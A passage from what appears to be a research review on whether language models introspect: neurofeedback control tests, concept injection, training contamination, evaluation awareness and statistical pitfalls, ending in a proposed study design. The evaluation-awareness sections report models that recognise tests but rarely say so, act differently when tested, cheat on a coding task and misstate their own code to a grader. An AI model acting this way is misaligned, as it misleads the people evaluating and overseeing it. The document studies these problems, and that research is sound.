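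Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a representation of the false answer while keeping the question the same. Gemma then predicted high dominance for that answer 47 percent of the time, up from 17 percent. They argue that a model relying on patterns in the text would not have changed its prediction. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection could have altered the model's representation of the name. In that case, a model that based its prediction on the name alone would also have changed it. The prediction therefore depends on the activations, but the model need not be monitoring its own beliefs.

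### Holding the sentence fixed

Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which the text does not reveal what the model should change. They told the model to maximize a score but to output only one specified sentence, which stayed the same for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe calculated from the activations the probability, p, that the sentence was positive. The model then saw a score, which the researchers calculated in one of three ways:

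- **Reward:** 100p, which rises as the activations become more positive.
- **Reverse:** 100 − 100p, which falls as they become more positive.
- **Random:** a number between 0 and 100 that has nothing to do with the activations.

Li and colleagues also fixed the sentence in their implicit control task, but their labeled examples showed what kind of sentence to aim for. A model could have planned to write about a kind action, and its activations could have reflected this plan even though the researchers replaced its output. Aoki and colleagues gave no labeled examples, so the model had to learn from the scores.

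The researchers tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3 models at five depths. Besides sentiment, they used probes for whether an action was morally acceptable and whether a statement was true, with about 250 sentences for each. After each turn, they also asked the models to classify the sentence themselves, and kept this exchange out of the main conversation.

At the middle layer, the sentiment probe's output, p, rose over the 50 turns with all three kinds of scoring. With reward scoring, a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the score shown to the model from 50 to 60, which looks like successful control. With reverse scoring, the same rise would lower the score from 50 to 40, moving the model away from its goal. With random scoring, it would not affect the score. The shared rise must therefore have a cause other than control, perhaps the repetition or the growing length of the conversation.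 Evidence of control would be a higher p at the end with reward scoring than with reverse scoring.

The researchers made 120 such comparisons, half using the probe and half using the models' own classifications. In 45 of them, the difference was statistically significant in the right direction. But the results were inconsistent:

- Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45 and truth for only 8.
- Qwen3 8B accounted for 19, but the larger Qwen3 32B for only 6.
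- In about a dozen of the 60 comparisons that used the probe, the difference pointed strongly in the wrong direction.

The effects were also small, all less than half a standard deviation for the probe. Telling the models that the score came from a probe on their activations did not help, since only 38 comparisons were then significant.

Some of the positive results may not reflect control either. When p drifts above 0.5, the model receives higher scores under reward scoring than under reverse scoring. If high scores make the conversation seem more positive, they could raise p further without the model controlling it. This might be one reason the effect appeared most often for sentiment.

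### Separating control from good guessing

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, addressed both the guessing problem and the drift. They used 42 measures of a model's activations, most with no obvious connection to the meaning of the text. They told the model to maximize its score in some sessions and minimize it in others.

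In the first experiment, a model wrote a new sentence on each turn to change either its own score or another model's. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts. They had learned from the feedback which sentences worked, and access to the activations behind the score gave them no detectable advantage.

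In the second experiment, the sentence stayed the same for 30 turns. To remove drift, the researchers also ran sessions with random scores and calculated:

control = (real − random, when told to raise the score) − (real − random, when told to lower it)

If a model's activations score 1 point higher with real feedback than with random feedback when it tries to raise the score, and 0.8 points lower when it tries to lower the score, the control effect is 1.8 points. Qwen3.5 27B had the largest effect, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6 27B came next with 1.1 points, and Gemma 4 31B reached only 0.4. For the other seven models, the effect was within 0.2 points of zero.

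This is better evidence of control than the earlier results, because the models could not choose their words and a general drift would cancel out. Encouraging numbers are also unlikely to explain the effect, since only two of the 42 measures concerned sentiment. Baldelli and colleagues caution that random scores might affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower its score, and they do not claim that the models introspected. Even if the effect is real, it is tiny compared with what the models achieved by choosing their words. When the researchers used probes that detect properties such as deception, no model learned to lower its score.

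### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey tested control without any feedback. He asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He then measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence, h, pointed in the same direction as the concept vector for aquariums, v:

similarity = (h · v) / (|h| · |v|)

The baseline was the same quantity calculated for unrelated words. All the models represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it, and less strongly when told not to, although most still exceeded the baseline. Promising a reward or punishment for thinking about the word had similar effects to direct instructions.

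The word appears in both versions of the prompt, so its presence could explain why the similarity exceeds the baseline in both, but not, by itself, why the two differ. The difference could come from the positive or negative wording around the word, so Lindsey tried prompts that kept this contrast without giving an instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". With Opus 4.1, the difference became much smaller or disappeared. It also shrank when the reward or punishment depended on whether the user thought about the word. The model was therefore responding to what it had been told to do.

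Baldelli and colleagues describe another result that the presence of a word in the prompt cannot explain. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, and found the correct number in its activations. The prompt did not contain that number, so the model must have computed it.

Such control may not involve a self-model. Lindsey suggests that a model told to think about aquariums uses much the same machinery as one told to write about them. He criticizes Li and colleagues' control task because the model may be preparing to write a certain kind of text, and acknowledges that his own test has a similar weakness. To reduce it, he told the models that they did not need to write anything about the word they were asked to think about. In Opus 4.1, the representation of that word faded to the baseline by the last layer, so it had little effect on the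 output. In the oldest models it remained above the baseline, which suggests that they were closer to writing the word.

The instruction also names the concept, whereas a person in decoded neurofeedback has to discover which internal state to change. To test self-knowledge, researchers could ask the model afterwards how strongly it had represented the word. Lindsey found that the strength varied considerably between sentences and words, even with the same instruction. If a model could report these differences more accurately than an observer who had read the same prompt and sentence, that would be evidence of privileged access.

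## What the experiments have in common and which errors recur

The table compares the eight families of experiments. The third column shows whether researchers measured how well an outsider could do with public information, and the fourth shows whether anything suggests that the agent represents its own states as states.

| Experiment | Ground truth | Observer compared? | Second-order representation? | Result |
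|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot body models | Measured shape and position | In one study | None, since a body is not a representation | Often accurate, and repairable after damage |
| Attention schemas | Recorded attention | In one study | Supplied or trained by the researchers | Helps small networks steer attention; accuracy seldom measured |
| Confidence ratings | Whether the answer is right | Yes, and observers often did as well | Some evidence in one model | Carries real but incomplete information about errors |
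| Opt-out tests | Answers given when the model cannot decline | No, only statistical controls for difficulty | None | Many models make weak use of their own uncertainty |
| Self-prediction | The model's actual behavior | Yes | None | An advantage for short answers after training, little elsewhere |
| Explaining choices | Recorded choices or trained preferences | Only a weak observer | None | Fairly accurate for trained preferences |
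| Concept injection | The vector that researchers added | No, but some studies added misleading prompts | Disputed | Some models detect a disturbance but often misname it |
| Neurofeedback | A probe's reading of the activations | Yes, and simple classifiers did as well | None | Reports need no private information; control is slight |

Ground truth is best for robots and small networks, but engineers usually supplied those agents' self-models or trained the agents to have them. The results also come from different models, tasks and years, so a better result in one row does not show that language models have more of that kind of self-knowledge than of another.

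### Training text about introspection

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds. This gives them what Lindsey calls a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. A model can therefore pass a test by imitating what people write about themselves, which philosophers call the gaming problem.

A model can also imitate more than wording. In *Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper on introspection in language models, Zakharova points out that a model might simulate a typical person's internal states to produce convincing text. A probe that finds "anxiety" in the activations may then have found the model's representation of an anxious character. Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by asking about facts that no text contains, such as preferences whose weights were chosen at random.

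Published experiments are a second source of contamination. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites eight studies from 2025 and 2026, one of which trains small models to introspect. Later models will probably have such papers in their training text.

How much prior knowledge of an experiment distorts the results depends on the test. A model that has learned the usual result of the stocking experiment can repeat it without knowing anything about its own choices. Knowing how concept injection works is less useful because it doesn't reveal which trials contain an injection, but it can still change the score. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put a summary of Lindsey's paper in the prompt, their model reported far more of the real injections and hardly any false ones. A new model might therefore outscore an old one because it learned about the experiment in training, even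 if both detect injections equally well.

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of specific evaluations, training environments and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam says the case for this rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments, and that experiments are under way. Filtering would have a drawback for tests of introspection, since the same background text seems to help some models report what they detect. Researchers could instead train two copies of a model, one with the published protocols and one without, and measure the difference.

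### Post-training can create a report or suppress it

A model's ability to detect injected concepts came from post-training, although learned refusals can hide it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the base model reports on itself accurately and that post-training only distorts those reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training on preferred and rejected responses about any single subject was enough for the detection rate to exceed the false positive rate by 3.8 to 14.9 percentage points.

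Refusals can lower a score, and a habit of agreeing with the user can raise it. Researchers can reduce both problems by asking questions that require neither a claim nor a denial, such as where an injection occurred. They can also vary the conversation format. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, for example, includes plain-text versions with no user, assistant or other roles.

### When a model recognizes the test

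People behave differently when they know they are in a study, and *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about models. Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. In one alignment evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in such a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

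A model's statements about being tested are also self-reports, and they can be incomplete. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often, 72 percent of the time, but disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

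Recognizing a test is also different from changing behavior because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognize every test and still be perfectly invariant, in which case recognizing the tests would not distort the results.

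Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured the effect in six OpenAI models by comparing a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

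The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized that they were being tested. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test concerned respect for warnings, but 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it concerned resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

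Other results at first seem to conflict with this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it had the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming task that tempted models to cheat. When peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result fits the idea that models respond to the apparent purpose of a test.

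The main danger in research on self-models is that the test changes the behavior the model has to report. Suppose a model respects warnings 46 percent of the time in a test and 70 percent in real work. If it predicts 70 percent, a researcher who has only the test results will score it as overconfident, although it has described its ordinary behavior correctly. Researchers should measure behavior and ask for the prediction under the same conditions, and say which conditions they mean.

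More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. It also notes that models with better scores on the warning test tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank models usefully even when the rates it measures differ from those in real use.

### Who is the subject?

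When a researcher asks a language model about "you", the word could refer to the weights, which many conversations share, to the processing in one conversation, or to the assistant character the model has learned to play. It could also include software outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus its harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of earlier steps. An agent whose harness stores notes can describe yesterday's work by reading them.

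Zakharova argues that the problem goes beyond an ambiguous word, because introspection needs a subject that persists while it examines its own states. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, a person persists through overlapping memories, beliefs and desires that cause one another in the right way. Zakharova follows Jonathan Birch in holding that a conversation with a language model has no such continuity. Computers in several data centers may process different steps of the conversation, and a written record that the model rereads at each step connects them.

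Zakharova thinks the assistant character does not fill the gap. A novelist can write a character's diary full of introspection, but no one in the story introspects. The novel at least has an author with a mind, whereas there may be nobody behind the model's character.

One reply, which Zakharova acknowledges, is that a subject might exist for a single pass through the network and introspect within it. Another is that the network links steps through stored intermediate results from earlier text, as well as through the written record. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed that these results can carry traces of an injected concept after the injection has stopped. This second reply is limited because, without an injection, the weights and the text determine the stored results, so a computer that lost them could recalculate them. Experiments on models can't settle whether this is the right kind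 of continuity, which is a question about persons.

#### Knowing whose state it is

Zakharova's second argument would apply even to a subject that lasted only a moment. A person who feels hungry may be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but can't sensibly wonder whether it is somebody else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. By contrast, a person who sees a torn coat in a crowded mirror can wonder whether the coat is their own.

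Philosophers disagree about what provides this immunity. Sydney Shoemaker held that being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, so a person never has to identify whose state it is. Gareth Evans thought the immunity depends on the source of the information, because some channels, such as the sense of one's own limbs, normally carry information only about oneself.

Comșa and Shanahan's temperature test fails on either account, because the model can judge that a text was produced at a high temperature while leaving open whether the text, and so the temperature, is its own. Zakharova suggests checking whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song, Lederman and colleagues looked for this advantage and did not find it.

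This argument is harder to apply to concept injection, because the injected concept is not in the text. But one model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* often reported its own injection as another model's, which seems to be this error.

A defender of model introspection could reply that immunity to misidentification is too strict a requirement. If Carruthers is right, people learn their own beliefs by interpreting cues, and cues can mislead. The humanoid robot that had to pick its own silhouette out of two could have picked the wrong one, but its body model was still accurate and useful. Immunity may be a mark of introspection in the strict sense, but a self-model doesn't need it.

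Zakharova's third argument is that looser definitions include too much. The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process in which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behavior. A network of thermostats also monitors its own states, adjusts itself and sends reports to the owner's phone. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that thermostats have no mental states. Zakharova replies that the mechanism could then be the same in a system that introspects and one that doesn't, so the definition does not explain what makes self-monitoring introspective. Her objection does not affect whether self-models are accurate, since a thermostat's report can be right or wrong whether or not we call it introspection.

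#### Matching the question to the subject

Experimenters can make progress without settling these disputes if they measure the same thing they ask the model about. A preference acquired in fine-tuning is stored in the weights, so it should show up in many separate conversations. An injected concept is present only during one run of the network. A question about the assistant's values may be about the character.

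Confusing the standard assistant with the particular copy that is answering can make a report look worse or better than it is. Weckauff and colleagues studied models that had learned to write insecure code and found that they described themselves as aligned while giving harmful answers. That description was false of the altered models, but it may have been true of the assistant character from the original post-training. To find out, researchers could ask the model about each separately.

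### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives an example of a possible shortcut. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to begin its answers to 500 ordinary questions with randomly chosen labels. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be, and it learned to give the right labels even though this question had not appeared in the training.

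The model may only have associated each question with a label. That association could produce the same label when the question appeared again inside a request for a prediction, which would look like self-prediction. The paper offers learned association as an explanation of current introspective abilities. A better test would be to ask the model about a property of the label, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and check whether it gives the same answer when asked about another model.

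Failures can also mislead, because a model may score lower if it tends not to delegate or uses only a few confidence values. Researchers can detect such failures by adding trials in which the prompt states the fact the model must report. A model that fails these trials has trouble with the instructions or the format, so its failure on the real test is uninformative.

Both kinds of error are hard to judge without a human score on the same task. A correlation of 0.4 between stated and actual preferences, for example, is about what parents choosing schools achieved, though it may look poor on its own. Liu and colleagues cite Steyvers and Peters's view that models and people still differ in important ways, including how much training improves their metacognition and whether the improvement carries over to new subjects. Testing that view requires giving models and people the same task and the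 same information, which Wu's experiments with swapped choices did not do.

### Choosing settings, grading replies and counting trials

When researchers report only the best of many layers, strengths and prompts, luck can look like an ability. Suppose a model says "yes" on 10 percent of trials regardless of what happens inside it, and researchers run 50 injection trials at each of 60 layers. At any one layer, the chance of getting at least ten "yes" answers, or 20 percent, is about 2.5 percent. The chance that at least one layer does so is:

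1 − (1 − 0.0245)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.77

Neighboring layers behave alike, so the real figure would be lower than 77 percent, but still much higher than 2.5 percent. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer, strength and prompt with one set of concepts, then testing those settings once on new concepts. Selecting the concepts that work best, as Zou and colleagues did, is reasonable for finding a mechanism but not for measuring how common an ability is.

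#### Models as graders

Researchers often use another language model to score free-form replies, and the grader's errors then become part of the result. Let h be the share of real cases that the grader detects and f the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. The true rate is then:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

If a grader detects 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, an observed rate of 18 percent corresponds to a true rate of (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10 percent. An observed rate of 10 percent would mean there were no real cases.

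Some of the figures on evaluation awareness depend on such a grader. According to cheema, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 used an investigator with interpretability tools to examine each transcript and a judge to score it from 1 to 10. The judge scored 43 percent of the transcripts 6 or higher, meaning that the model had apparently treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Without the judge's error rates, it is hard to say how much of the difference is real. cheema adds that the published results give little information about the direction or size of the effect on behavior.

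Human graders are not always more accurate than automatic ones. When peralice skimmed solutions that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed to be malfunctioning. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Researchers should have people check a random sample of replies against the underlying evidence rather than the model's account of it. Better still, they can design questions that simple software can score.

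#### Small effects in large samples

Language models can complete thousands of trials in an afternoon, so even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If a model predicts its own behavior correctly in 52 percent of 10,000 trials and an observer does so in 50 percent of another 10,000, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. Yet the model's advantage would be only one extra correct prediction in 50. Researchers should decide before the experiment how large an effect must be to matter.

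The trials are also less independent than they look. Ten thousand trials might consist of 50 concepts with 200 trials each, and a model that detects "justice" once will probably detect it again. If m is the number of trials per concept and ρ is the correlation between trials with the same concept, the effective sample size is:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

With a correlation of only 0.1 between trials that share a concept, the 10,000 trials give about as much information as 480 independent ones. Adding more trials would hardly help unless they used new concepts. Similarly, a claim about language models in general requires testing many different models, no matter how many times each one answers.

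### A study that avoids most of these errors

The following study develops the proposed opt-out test, using invented facts to check whether a language model knows which facts it has learned. Knowledge is a good target because researchers can randomly choose what each copy of a model learns.

The researchers would invent 800 people and assign each a random birthplace from 50 invented towns. They would make ten copies of each of four open models from different developers. Every copy would learn the birthplaces of a different random half of the people. The training text would mention all 800 people, and the subject of their birthplaces, equally often, so that a copy could not succeed just by recognizing a familiar name or question. It would never mention which facts the copy had learned.

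Each copy would then do five tasks in separate conversations, without written reasoning:

1. **Recall.** The copy names each person's birthplace, and software checks the answer. The study goes ahead only if the copy gets at least 80 percent of the learned birthplaces right and does no better than guessing, about 2 percent, on the others.
2. **Choice.** The copy sees two names, one from each half, and picks the person whose birthplace it would rather be asked about. It sees each pair in both orders and replies with a label.
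3. **Choice for a partner.** The prompt describes a partner that learned either the same birthplaces as the copy or exactly the other half. The copy picks the question that the partner should get.
4. **Format check.** The copy repeats both kinds of choice with a list of the birthplaces it has learned in the prompt. It should now be right nearly every time.
5. **Update.** The researchers teach the copy half of the birthplaces it had not learned. It then chooses between people whose birthplaces it has just learned and people whose birthplaces it still does not know.

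Because the agent must choose between two names, a general reluctance to decline questions or a tendency to say "yes" cannot affect the result. Neither the original training text nor the apparent difficulty of a question can help the agent choose correctly, since the assignment is random.

To check for evaluation awareness, the researchers would present a third of the pairs as routine work on a reference database, a third as a memory test, and a third as a test of politeness. If the scores differed widely between the three groups, the copies would be responding partly to what they thought the task was for.

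#### Observers, people and sample size

An observer who knows only the names should be right half the time, because a person's name gives no clue to whether a copy learned that person's birthplace. The researchers would check this with a simple classifier and a second copy of the same model. Both would study 100 practice pairs labeled with the right choices, help that the copy under test would not get. If either observer did clearly better than 50 percent on new pairs, the materials would be leaking information.

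Sixty volunteers would provide a human baseline. They would learn 20 of 40 birthplaces, return the next day, make the same kinds of choices, and then take the recall test. People would forget more than the models, so the comparison would use only pairs in which the person or copy could recall the learned birthplace.

The researchers would use the 100 practice pairs to settle the wording of the prompts and keep the other 300 for the final test. They would treat each copy, rather than each answer, as one observation. If the copies' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average score of a model's ten copies would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Before starting, the researchers would set 60 percent as the smallest score of practical interest.

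#### What the results would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The copy's choices for itself are right well over 60 percent of the time, before and after the update, and observers stay at 50 percent | Evidence for an accurate self-model of knowledge, with privileged access |
| The copy also chooses correctly for both kinds of partner | Stronger evidence that it represents what it knows as its own knowledge |
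| The copy chooses the question it can answer for every partner | It is drawn to questions that bring an answer to mind |
| Choices are near 50 percent, but recall and the format check are good | Evidence against an accurate self-model of knowledge |
| Choices are good at first but fail after the update | The self-model is out of date |
| The copy fails the format check | No evidence either way |

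The partner task addresses the first-order explanation that Carruthers gave for monkeys. A copy that only preferred the question with the stronger answer would choose well for itself and for a partner with the same knowledge, but wrongly for a partner with the opposite knowledge. To succeed with both partners, it would have to combine information about its own memory with a description of what the partner knows. But it might do this just by comparing the strength of two possible answers and reversing the result when the prompt requires it. Researchers would need to examine the activations to find out whether the network has a separate representation of what it knows.

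An average between 50 and 60 percent would be the hardest to interpret. With enough copies, even 54 percent would be statistically significant and would show that some private information influenced the choice. But the copies would still choose the wrong question in 46 of every 100 pairs, too many for anyone to rely on their judgment of what they know.
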